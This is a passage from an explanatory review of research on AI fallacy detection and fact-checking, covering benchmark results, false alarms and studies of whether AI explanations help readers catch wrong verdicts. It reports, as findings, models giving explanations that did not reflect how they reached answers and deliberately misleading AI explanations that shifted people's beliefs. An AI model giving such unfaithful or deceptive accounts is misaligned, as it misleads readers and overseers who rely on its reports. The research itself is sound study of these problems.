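A user can contest the verdict by changing an argument's score or adding an argument. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim, and lowering the score of a badly reasoned attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the verdict. They also prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's final score. A chatbot offers no such guarantee when a user objects to its answer.

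The Kepler example also shows a limit to this. A user might object that a controversial book isn't necessarily a banned one, and lower the supporting argument's score to 0.5. With a neutral starting score, the final score would fall to 0.4 and the verdict would become "false". With a starting score of 0.71, it would fall only to 0.57 and the verdict would stay "true". To reverse the verdict in that case, the user would have to lower the supporting argument's score below about 0.41 or dispute the starting score, which has no argument attached.

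### The gains side by side

All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100. "Detecting" means deciding whether a text contains a fallacy, and "naming" means deciding which one. Figures in different rows come from different tests, so only the two numbers within a row can be compared.

| Help given | Model | Test and measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of connectives (Lei and Huang) | Llama 2 7B, trained | Reddit comments, detecting (F1) | 73.6 | 76.7 |
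| Tree of connectives | Llama 2 7B, trained | Reddit comments, naming (macro-F1) | 77.2 | 84.0 |
| Instruction to work out the logical structure first | GPT-3.5, prompted | Argotario, detecting (F1) | 25.2 | 75.1 |
| Extracted patterns (Papadopulos and colleagues) | GPT-4o | LOGIC, naming (accuracy) | 62.7 | 73.2 |
| Patterns extracted from LOGIC | o4-mini | Election debates, naming (accuracy) | 67.3 | 65.5 |
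| Yes-or-no checks (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 232 fallacies, naming (accuracy) | 42.2 | 55.2 |
| Yes-or-no checks | GPT-4o | Same | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Yes-or-no checks and graph | GPT-4o | Same | 44.0 | 47.8 |
| Missing premise written by a person (Glockner and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Missci, naming (first choice right) | 31.7 | 73.8 |
| Arguments for and against (Freedman and colleagues) | Average of 22 tests | True-or-false claims (accuracy) | 66.4 | 66.7 |

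In the last row, "without" means the model only stated its confidence in the claim. The average covers seven models on three sets of claims, plus GPT-4o on one of those sets.

Most of the scores improve, some by a lot. But most of the rows concern naming rather than detection, and several of the largest gains have explanations other than structure.

### How much comes from structure

Extra steps alone can produce gains of this size. Pan and colleagues found that prompting in several rounds raised Llama 3 8B's macro-F1 by an average of 7.5 points over a single prompt, and GPT-4's by 1.6. These figures probably overstate the gains slightly, because they use the best method for each dataset, chosen after seeing the scores. The methods that did best overall had the model think about the text first, without setting out any premises.

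The gain from extracted patterns is harder to attribute to extra reasoning, because o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 already reason at length before they answer, and their accuracy still rose by 10.5 and 7.8 points. Definitions don't explain the gain either, because average accuracy across the six models that Papadopulos and colleagues tested rose by 1.4 points with definitions, compared with 1.9 with hand-written logical forms and 8.5 with the extracted patterns.

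Labelled examples explain the gain much better. Another version of the test replaced the patterns in the prompt with the example of each fallacy from LOGIC's training set that was most similar to the text. The average gain was 8.4 points, almost exactly the same as with the patterns. The patterns therefore seem to be a compact way of giving the model what the training examples contain.

The results on election debates support this reading. Patterns extracted from LOGIC lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the debates by almost two points, though macro-F1 improved from 50.8 to 56.3. Patterns extracted from the debates raised accuracy from 67.3% to 74.1%, and similar examples from the debates raised it to 81.7%. If the patterns from LOGIC described how arguments go wrong, they should have transferred better to the debates.

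Lei and Huang's results for Llama 2 are the best evidence that structure itself helps, because both versions of the model trained on the same examples. Adding the tree raised the F1 score for detection by about three points on each of three datasets, and the macro-F1 for naming by five to seven. Some of this gain may come from the list of numbers that goes into the model along with the tree, since a second language model processes the text to help produce that list. With only the written version of the tree, the gains fell to one to two points for detection and about three for naming.

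Counting connectives ought to give a model a hint about which fallacy a text contains, but almost none about whether it contains one. Lei and Huang report that fallacious and non-fallacious texts use the ten relations in very similar proportions, while different fallacies favour different relations. A false dilemma, for instance, tends to contain "or".

The checklist is also a fairly well-controlled test, because Wang and colleagues gave the models the descriptions of all 232 fallacies in the baseline too. Only the format changed. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 13 points, but GPT-4o lost seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost four. The researchers think Claude followed the instructions better.

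All three models improved when they also had the graph, but this result is inflated. Wang and colleagues built the graph from the models' baseline mistakes, then tested it on the same 232 statements. The graph therefore showed the models which confusions to look out for on that test.

### Sound arguments and extraction errors

A structural method should do best at telling fallacies from matched sound arguments, since the two differ only in their reasoning. Most of the tests above don't test this. LOGIC, Missci and the 232 statements contain only bad arguments, so they don't measure how often a model wrongly flags a good one. Glockner and colleagues warn against using their models in practice for this reason.

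Lei and Huang's detection tests include texts without a fallacy, and the published precision and recall allow a rough count of the false alarms. On Argotario, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 2 of 86 fallacy-free texts with the plain prompt and about 46, more than half, when it had to work out the logical structure first. Its F1 score still tripled, because it had found hardly any fallacies with the plain prompt. The fallacy-free texts were also easy ones, since most of those that Singh and colleagues sampled weren't arguments.

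On climate texts, the trained Llama 2 and Flan-T5 models with trees both found all the fallacies, with a precision of 69%. About 69% of the test texts were fallacious, so both models must have flagged every text. Their F1 of 81.8 was the highest in the comparison, but a program that labeled every text fallacious would get the same score.

Llama 2 did better on the other two datasets, finding more fallacies with the tree without raising more false alarms. False alarms fell from about 30 to 26 on Argotario and stayed at about 62 of 164 on Reddit. But a detector that flags 38% of ordinary sound comments is still far from usable, and it would probably do worse on matched arguments.

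Critical questions should do better in principle, because a real expert passes a check that a talk-show host fails. In practice, each question gives the system another chance to be wrong. Suppose a model wrongly gives a damaging answer to one in ten questions about sound arguments. Walton's scheme for expert opinion has six questions. If the errors are independent and one damaging answer is enough for a flag, the system will flag 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, of sound arguments from expert opinion. It would do better to weigh the answers together, as Hahn and Hornikx recommend.

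Mistakes at an early stage also carry over to later ones. If the classifier mistakes an argument from correlation for an argument from expert opinion, the system will answer the wrong questions. Wang and colleagues saw this in a version of their test that asked models for a broad category of fallacy, then a narrower one, then the name. Accuracy fell from above 42% to about 25%. Most errors occurred at the middle level, and the models rarely revised their earlier choices, although they were free to.

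Papadopulos and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when a model has to extract the logical form itself. Averaged over six models, accuracy on LOGIC was 60.2% with a plain prompt and 69.0% when the model had to match the text to one of the supplied patterns. When the model first had to write out the text's logical form and then match that, accuracy was 65.6%, so the extra step removed more than a third of the gain. The loss would probably be larger on news articles, because LOGIC's examples are short and clear.

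These experiments used models from 2022 to 2025, and current ones should make fewer extraction errors. A stronger model will also get more right without being given the argument's structure, so better extraction doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain.

### Whether the stated structure produced the verdict

A written-out argument looks like an account of how the system reached its verdict, so readers may trust the verdict more, but for most of these methods the account may be wrong.

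Papadopulos and colleagues report that models often skipped the step of matching an argument's logical form to a pattern. In one example, o4-mini was given the text "People nowadays only vote with their emotions instead of their brains" and wrote its logical form as "All A only do B instead of C". It then chose a pattern about generalising from a small sample and answered "hasty generalisation", which is the correct label. But the form doesn't mention a sample, so the model seems to have produced the label first and then picked the pattern that went with it.

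Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their checklist. Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to work through every check, but when questioned it answered that it had often made its first choice by intuitive pattern recognition. A model's account of how it works is weak evidence, though this one fits the researchers' other observations. Sending each check as a separate query would force the model to answer them all, but this took the researchers two days for 27 examples.

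In Missci, the premise a model writes can fail to match the fallacy label it gives. When Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 a premise it had written and asked it to name the fallacy again, it chose the same label 61% of the time. Llama 2 did so about 40% of the time with the same prompt. A tool that displayed both the premise and the label would often show a reason that doesn't match the label.

Freedman and colleagues address this problem best, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic that turns their scores into a verdict. But the language model assigns those scores, and nothing explains why one argument gets 0.85 and another 0.70.

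The arguments also add little accuracy. When the claim started from a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments could decide the verdict, average accuracy with one supporter and one attacker was 61.0%. Asking the model directly whether the claim was true gave 67.3%, and guessing would give 50%. Asking directly was more accurate in 21 of the 22 comparisons. Accuracy recovered only when the calculation started from the model's own confidence, which was almost as accurate without any arguments. The displayed arguments therefore accurately record the calculation, but on average they have little effect on the verdict.

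Researchers could test whether any of these systems relies on the extracted structure by replacing it with a wrong one, for instance by swapping the mayor text's hidden assumption for one about the city's budget. If the verdict stayed the same, the structure played little part in it.

An extracted assumption can be useful even if it didn't influence the model's verdict, because a fact-checker can still look up whether it is true.

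## Whether explanations help readers notice a wrong verdict

The explanation given for a wrong verdict may help readers notice the mistake or make it more convincing. To find out which, researchers have to analyze right and wrong verdicts separately.

Suppose people accept a tool's right verdicts 60% of the time and its wrong ones 50% of the time. If an explanation raises these figures to 80% and 70%, it has made the tool more persuasive, but people are no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. If it changes them to 65% and 35%, it has helped people notice mistakes. Average accuracy can hide this difference, because people who accept every verdict from a usually reliable tool will usually be right.

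### Explanations that defend the verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game whose players try to fool one another with statements based on Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. There were five groups of 16 participants, and one group saw only the claims. Along with the claims, a second group saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, a fourth saw both, and a fifth saw a pair of ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

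ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of the claims. On those, people who read its explanation gave the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people who saw only the claim. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim. Readers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

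Everyone in this experiment who saw ChatGPT's verdict also saw an explanation, so the verdict alone may have caused most of the harm. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of answers and explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from "Theta", an assistant the researchers had invented, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

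Without links, adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67% to 78%, and agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. (People favoured the wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it added an explanation.

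Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found a similar effect on news headlines. Their 589 participants rated how true each of 20 headlines was on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's feedback, and could then change the rating. Some people got only a label, "true" or "false", and others also got a reason written by GPT-3. Some of the labels were deliberately wrong. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a reason increased these shifts by a further 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively.

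People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected against misleading reasons. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, easier to convince of a false headline. Misleading reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotional content may explain this. Honest feedback may also have less room to change ratings when people already lean towards the right answer.

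Explanations had the smallest effect on people's acceptance of wrong answers in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems, mostly too hard for them to solve, from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1 and earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Those who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation defending the answer accepted 74% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones.

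Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that such explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation, and was 44% in the group that read a defence. The explanations increased people's acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. They still didn't help people notice mistakes, since people accepted slightly more of the wrong answers than before.

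### Noticing that an explanation is faulty

Some wrong explanations contain a mistake that a careful reader can spot. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who correctly rejected ChatGPT's explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx.

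Kim and colleagues found self-contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers. Theta, for example, wrongly answered "yes" to the Brazil question, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which would give Brazil about half the continent's people. People agreed with the self-contradictory wrong answers 70% of the time and with the consistent ones 83% of the time. With no explanation, they agreed with wrong answers 73% of the time, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. The self-contradictory explanations covered only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

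Danry and colleagues tested a subtler fault, explanations that don't logically support their label. They broke each GPT-3 explanation into premises and a conclusion and called it logically valid if the label had to be true whenever the explanation was. An invalid explanation might consist of true statements that are irrelevant to the label. When GPT-3 argued that a false headline was true, people believed the headline about 0.35 points less if the argument was invalid than if it was valid. Giving reasons had raised belief in false headlines by roughly the same amount, though the two figures come from different statistical models.

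When GPT-3 argued that a true headline was false, invalid arguments were about as persuasive as valid ones. This part of the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain fallacies to readers. A reader who sees a climatologist's good argument flagged as an appeal to authority is in much the same position as one who sees a true headline marked false. Both are given a reason to reject something sound, and the headline readers didn't reliably notice when that reason failed to support the label.

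I would not rely much on either half, though. Danry and colleagues used 28 headlines, each with one misleading explanation. That gives perhaps seven explanations for each combination of true or false headline and valid or invalid explanation, so one or two unusually convincing ones could have produced the difference.

### Showing the evidence

Another option is to show readers the source material instead of an explanation. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia passages and never saw ChatGPT's verdict were right on 79% of the claims that ChatGPT got right and 54% of those it got wrong. Overall they did about as well as people who read ChatGPT's explanations (73% and 74%), and their mistakes were less closely tied to ChatGPT's. But they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who read explanations.

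Showing the passages and the explanation together didn't combine the advantages of both. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages and 35% for those who saw only the explanation. They also took the longest, at 2.7 minutes. Each group had 16 people, and ChatGPT was wrong about roughly four of each person's 20 claims, so the three percentages are too uncertain to rank with confidence.

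In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding source links to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. Even those who opened a link were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources tended to be accurate.

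Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave none. That rule was harmless in this experiment because Theta gave links as often with wrong answers as with right ones, but it would be easy to exploit on a real website.

Results were much better when researchers put the evidence in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review eight claims from fact-checking sites. Each claim came with a verdict from a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click once to open the two documents the model had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what had made the model more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

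One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The verdict came with an explanation that the claim was based on a misquotation. The original writer had said that a badly placed windmill might never recover the energy used to build it, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Participants could open the document and find the passage.

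People chose to use the system's right verdicts 73% of the time and its wrong verdicts 36% of the time. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. People used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

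This is the best evidence that explanations needn't cause overreliance, but it doesn't show that the documents prevented it, because every group had them. It was also easy for participants to be cautious, because they chose between using the system's verdict and deciding to "do more research". They could reject a wrong verdict without knowing the right one, whereas Kim and colleagues made people answer yes or no. With about 70 people in each group, a small increase in overreliance could also have gone undetected.

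Warren and colleagues first planned to ask whether each claim was true. They changed the question after trial participants focused on the documents and paid little attention to the AI system. They also set a limit of five minutes per claim.

Two other findings suggest how relying on explanations could go wrong outside the laboratory. People who saw no explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55–57% for those who read one, so explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. This did no measurable harm when there were two short documents and the explanations quoted from them. Participants also didn't know where the documents came from, and some treated statistics as a sign of a good source. The 12% in the mayor text would make the same impression.

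### Arguments for both sides

A tool could instead give the reader a case for the verdict and a case against it. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. When ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong, people who read both arguments judged the claim correctly 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who read the one-sided explanation. When the verdict was right, people who read both arguments did worse, at 73% compared with 87%.

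They did worse because a language model can write a plausible case for almost anything. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he ranks third, and its argument against gave his real rank, fifth. A reader who didn't know baseball had no way to choose between them. Two-sided explanations worked best when one side was visibly weak, or when ChatGPT failed to argue its assigned side and both texts reached the same answer.

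By these figures, a one-sided explanation gives readers better results overall than a two-sided one only if the tool is right more than 60% of the time. Palod and colleagues also tested a two-sided explanation, and its readers accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. Compared with the results for their one-sided explanation, this puts the break-even point at about 64%, close to the 60% estimated from a quite different task.

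Both estimates are rough. In the study by Palod and colleagues, each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54% with no explanation to 47% with a two-sided one is about seven judgements. But the break-even point matters for fallacy detection if it is anywhere near 60%. If one argument in ten is fallacious, 54% of the flags from the best detector compared earlier would be correct, and for most of the detectors the figure would be about a third or less. A tool that is wrong this often should also give the case for the writer.

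However, a generated case against a verdict can be very weak. For one integral that DeepSeek had solved correctly, the reasons why the answer "might be incorrect" were mostly mistakes people can make on such a problem, such as getting a sign wrong. None of them was a reason to think that DeepSeek had made a mistake. Someone who can't do the integral may not be able to tell such reasons from a real objection.

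Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, studied explanations that happened to conflict. For each PolitiFact claim in the study, GPT-4o wrote two short explanations. The content explanation covered wording and sentence structure, such as emotional or vague language. The social explanation covered the speaker's job, party and record with fact-checkers, and the setting of the claim. Each explanation pointed towards "true" or "false", and participants saw no overall verdict.

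In an experiment with 213 people and claims about COVID-19, people without explanations judged 58% of the claims correctly. Content explanations raised this to 73% and social explanations to 71%, but the difference between the two was not significant. When people saw both explanations, their accuracy was 85% if the explanations agreed and 61% if they disagreed.

In a second experiment, 231 people read one explanation and then the other, on claims about COVID-19 or politics. When the explanations agreed, accuracy was between 69% and 78%. When they disagreed, it was between 22% and 35%, while people who had no explanation were 48% accurate on COVID-19 claims and 56% accurate on political ones. Each claim was either true or false, so one of the two conflicting explanations always supported the correct verdict, but people usually followed the other one.

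Gong and colleagues don't report which explanation was wrong in these cases, so it is hard to tell why. The contrast with Si and colleagues' study is still informative, because ChatGPT's opposing arguments there dealt with the same facts from the same passages, which let readers compare them directly. An observation about emotional language doesn't address the same point as one about a politician's record, and neither is evidence about the claim itself.

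Agreement between the explanations was also a poor sign of accuracy. In the researchers' full pool of claims, GPT-4o's verdict was right for 87% of claims where its two explanations disagreed, but only 44% of those where they agreed. Readers still found agreement reassuring. This helped them in the experiment only because the explanations for the selected claims must have been mostly right.

### Trusting the checker

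Many studies ask people how much they trust or like explanations. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes one such study by Mengqi Liao, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues at Penn State. They showed 291 people in the US simulated social media posts with six news headlines. The posts carried fact-check labels that named either an AI system or human fact-checkers. The labels came with a reference to contradicting information, a note about suspicious wording, or no reason.

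People trusted AI and human checkers equally overall, but they trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and humans more to piece together evidence. This stereotype has some truth in it, since the systems in the Italian fallacy contest were good at finding emotive language and bad at finding faults in reasoning. People also preferred any explanation to none. Liao thinks explanations may help people calibrate their trust, but McVerry gives no results for wrong labels, which would show whether they do.

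An experiment on political headlines that Matthew DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024 suggests that readers should not trust a model's fact-checks as much as a human's, at least for the models of that time. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not, on average, make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. These errors and uncertain answers therefore offset any benefit its correct verdicts might have had, although a stronger model would make fewer of them.

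People can also rate an explanation as helpful when it makes their judgments less accurate. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people rated the one-sided defences as helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, but those defences led them to accept the most wrong answers. In the first experiment by Gong and colleagues, participants found two conflicting explanations more useful than one, but were less accurate with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three properties that such ratings tend to blur: whether people find an explanation understandable, whether it helps them do the task, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Good ratings establish the first but provide very little evidence of the other two. User tests of fallacy-highlighting tools such as Skeptik mostly collected ratings.

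### Why the results conflict

The table shows how often people accepted the AI system's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. The last column is the difference in percentage points. It would be 100 for people who accepted every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 for people who accepted everything.

| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
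|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| | One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| | Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 |
| | Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| | Links | 73% | 68% | 5 |
| | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 3 |
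| Warren and colleagues | Verdict and documents | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| | With explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 |
| | With explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| | One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| | Model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| | Arguments for both sides | 68% | 47% | 21 |

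In the rows for Si and colleagues without a one-sided explanation, people never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so "accepted" means only that their answer matched it. The studies also used different questions, so figures can't be compared directly across studies.

In the studies by Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues, which included a group that saw only the answer, adding a one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers by about four or five points and of right answers by 11 to 14. The explanation therefore slightly improved overall accuracy in both studies, at least when half the answers were right, so reports that explanations "increase overreliance" and that they "improve accuracy" can describe the same data.

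Most of the remaining disagreement depends on what readers could check. Participants in the exam study couldn't solve the problems and had nothing to consult, so they could judge only whether an explanation sounded right. Kim's participants could have checked with a click, but most didn't leave the page. Warren's participants had the documents in the same window, short enough to read in five minutes, and nearly all looked at them. The explanations in that study also quoted the documents, so people knew what to look for.

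Evidence helps readers notice a wrong verdict only if it bears on the point in dispute. In Kim's study, opening a source did not keep most participants from a wrong answer. In the study by Si and colleagues, people did worse when the Wikipedia passages lacked some of the sentences needed to settle the claim.

An explanation that argues one side gives readers no reason to look further, which is probably why so few of Kim's participants had follow-up questions. Presenting both sides gives readers a reason to hesitate, but it also makes them hesitate over correct verdicts. In the exam study, the full record of a model's reasoning did as well as the two-sided explanation, with a 21-point difference between acceptance of right and wrong answers for each, although Palod and colleagues single out the two-sided version as the only real improvement. The full record achieved this difference in another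 way, by raising acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones.

Some of the conflict is probably noise. A study with separate groups would need roughly 1,000 judgements of wrong answers in each group to detect a rise in acceptance from 78% to 83%. Palod and colleagues had about 100, and Si and colleagues had about 70.

### Explanations of bad reasoning

Most of these experiments tested explanations of factual claims, such as those about Neptune, Brazil and windmills, which a document could confirm or refute. Gong and colleagues tested explanations about wording and speakers, and the Penn State researchers tested references to evidence and notes about wording. The exam problems involved reasoning, but only the model's own reasoning towards an answer. Only Danry and colleagues varied whether an argument was logically valid, and that argument came from the AI system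 rather than the headline.

None of these studies tested whether readers can tell if a flag on a text's reasoning is right when the text's statements are all true. A fallacy detector would put readers in this situation, where wrong verdicts could be harder to notice than in fact-checking.

In the case against fallacy labels, the mayor text is fair in the city that lost its night patrols and misleading in the one with new parking rules. A detector attaches the same warning to it in both: "The writer gives no sign that the policies caused the rise." Readers who check this reason against the text will find it accurate in both cities. It would give them good grounds to doubt the mayor's responsibility in the parking city, but would mislead them about the city that lost its patrols. An explanation of a factual error often contains something readers can catch, such as a population figure that doesn't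 fit, but this reason is true even where the conclusion readers draw from it is wrong.

The results on facts suggest that a tool should show the flag and the figures that distinguish the two cities side by side, rather than putting the figures behind a link.

Other wrong flags, such as Skeptik's on the remark about cold weather in Iowa, should be easier to notice than factual errors because everything a reader needs is on the page. How often readers would notice them is unknown, but seven in ten participants in Kim's study accepted the contradictory answers, so many readers may miss these flags too.

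A direct test would be fairly easy to build from the matched arguments that Singh and colleagues used to evaluate detectors. Participants would read both fallacies and sound arguments with the same schemes, and a tool would flag some of each. One group would see only the flag. The other groups would also see either a reason for it, the hidden assumption written out, outside evidence, or a case both for and against the writer. The researchers would record how strongly participants believed each conclusion, separately for the fallacies and the sound arguments, to see whether any addition improved discernment.

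## Whether teaching readers to question arguments works better

The warning "The writer gives no sign that the policies caused the rise" misleads readers in the city where the mayor halved the night patrols. The question "Did crime rise in the neighbouring cities too?" would help readers there, where the answer supports the writer's two sentences, and in the city with the new parking rules, where the answer undermines them. The tool can show this question without knowing which city the text is about.

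Somebody still has to find the answer to a question, and most people in the overreliance experiment with source links never opened a link. Many people who favor using questions therefore want readers to learn to ask them unprompted, about texts that no tool has flagged.

### Questions in place of explanations

Valdemar Danry and others compared questions with explanations in a 2023 study. They asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some people had no help, some read an AI system's explanation, and some read the same information framed as a question. For a text that blames a new mayor for a rise in crime, the explanation might be "A rise after the election doesn't show that the mayor caused it", and the question might be "If crime rises after an election, does it follow that the new mayor caused the rise?" People who saw questions recognised flawed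 statements better than people who saw explanations or had no help.

However, the AI system in this experiment was always right, so the result suggests only that people make better use of good advice when it comes as a question. It doesn't show what happens when a tool questions a sound argument. Many readers may take "Does it follow?" as a polite way of saying no.

### Where the questions come from

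A tool that helps readers question real texts has to generate the questions itself. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) defines this task as producing the questions someone would need to ask to judge whether a text's arguments are acceptable. Calvo Figueras and Agerri consider this a better use of language models than writing counterarguments, because a model can identify what a text leaves open without up-to-date knowledge.

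One of their examples, from the 2016 US election debates, is the argument that people are pouring into the country and that when this happens, Americans lose their jobs. Walton's questions for arguments from cause to effect include how strong the general rule is and whether other factors could interfere in this case.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri produced questions in two ways. They filled in Walton's templates by hand for arguments whose schemes other researchers had already labelled, but about 39% of the resulting questions needed their grammar corrected and ten were meaningless. They also prompted two language models, whose questions were more fluent but often were irrelevant to the argument or didn't challenge it.

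The two methods also produced different kinds of questions. The template questions were mostly about the links between premises, while the models' questions were mostly about evidence or the definitions of terms. For the mayor text, a model might produce "What evidence shows that the city is dangerous?", while a template would produce a question about whether something else could have caused the rise. Only the template's question distinguishes the two cities. If models continue to produce mostly questions about evidence, they will be weakest on texts whose facts are correct. These were 2024 models, though, and current ones probably produce better questions.

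Good questions seem to help readers judge arguments. Calvo Figueras and Agerri describe a chatbot by Musi and others that asked users critical questions drawn from a database of 1,500 fact-checked news stories. Its users became better overall at identifying fallacious arguments. But people had prepared that database in advance, and automatic question generation is meant to replace that work.

### A tutor that argues back

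A longer conversation could follow up on the reader's answers. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a tutor that debates a fallacious text with someone who believes it is sound. LFTutor divides each of the learner's replies into a claim, the grounds for it, and the warrant, the assumption linking the two.

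For every reply, LFTutor first checks whether the learner has made the point before, and asks for a new one if so. Otherwise it looks for the earliest problem on a fixed list and responds to that one alone:

- If the learner asks what is wrong with the text, it explains.
- If the learner gives no evidence, it asks for some.
- If the evidence has no stated link to the claim, it challenges the hidden assumption.
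- If the argument is complete but flawed, it offers a refutation.

Another model then checks that the response does what the chosen strategy requires.

In tests with GPT-4o playing the learner, LFTutor avoided eight common tutoring faults in an average of 84.5% of dialogues, compared with 31.2% for GPT-4o with a simple instruction to act as an educator. The widest gap was in asking the learner for evidence, which LFTutor did in 96.1% of dialogues and the plain version in 11.1%. The learner also easily persuaded the plain version to change its view of the text. It kept its view in only 8.7% of dialogues, compared with 87.9% for LFTutor.

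Twenty people then debated LFTutor and the plain version for five to ten rounds each, on statements from US presidential debates. They rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the plain version 3.35. Shi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone spotted fallacies better afterwards. That matters because users of the Zurich propaganda tool felt more aware without judging any better.

The emphasis on holding a position is also a little worrying. The researchers chose two statements that participants had voted logically valid, and LFTutor asked questions meant to persuade them that the statements were invalid. If the participants were right about either statement, a tutor that never gives way would have taught them to reject a good argument.

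### Inoculation

Inoculation warns people about a misleading technique before they meet it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) describes its two parts as a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation that exposes the trick in advance. The refuted trick is the "weakened dose", by analogy with a vaccine.

In the first of two experiments, 714 Americans estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans cause global warming. The true figure is about 97%. Reading a mock news article that gave contrarian scientists equal space lowered the average estimate from 68.9% to 63.5%. Among people who, before the article, read how the tobacco industry staged fake debates to confuse the public, the average was 70.0%, so this inoculation cancelled the article's effect.

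But simply telling people about the 97% beforehand raised the estimate to 86.1%, and adding the inoculation to that fact didn't help (83.9%). This weakens the case for teaching skills rather than facts, although the comparison favours the fact because those participants had just read the number they were asked to estimate.

The second experiment, with 392 people, is closer to teaching a skill. The misleading text was the petition with 31,000 signatories. The inoculation described an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians vouched for a brand of cigarettes, and it did not mention the petition. The petition alone lowered the average estimate of agreement from 54.5% to 44.5%, while people who had read about the cigarettes first gave an average of 51.6%.

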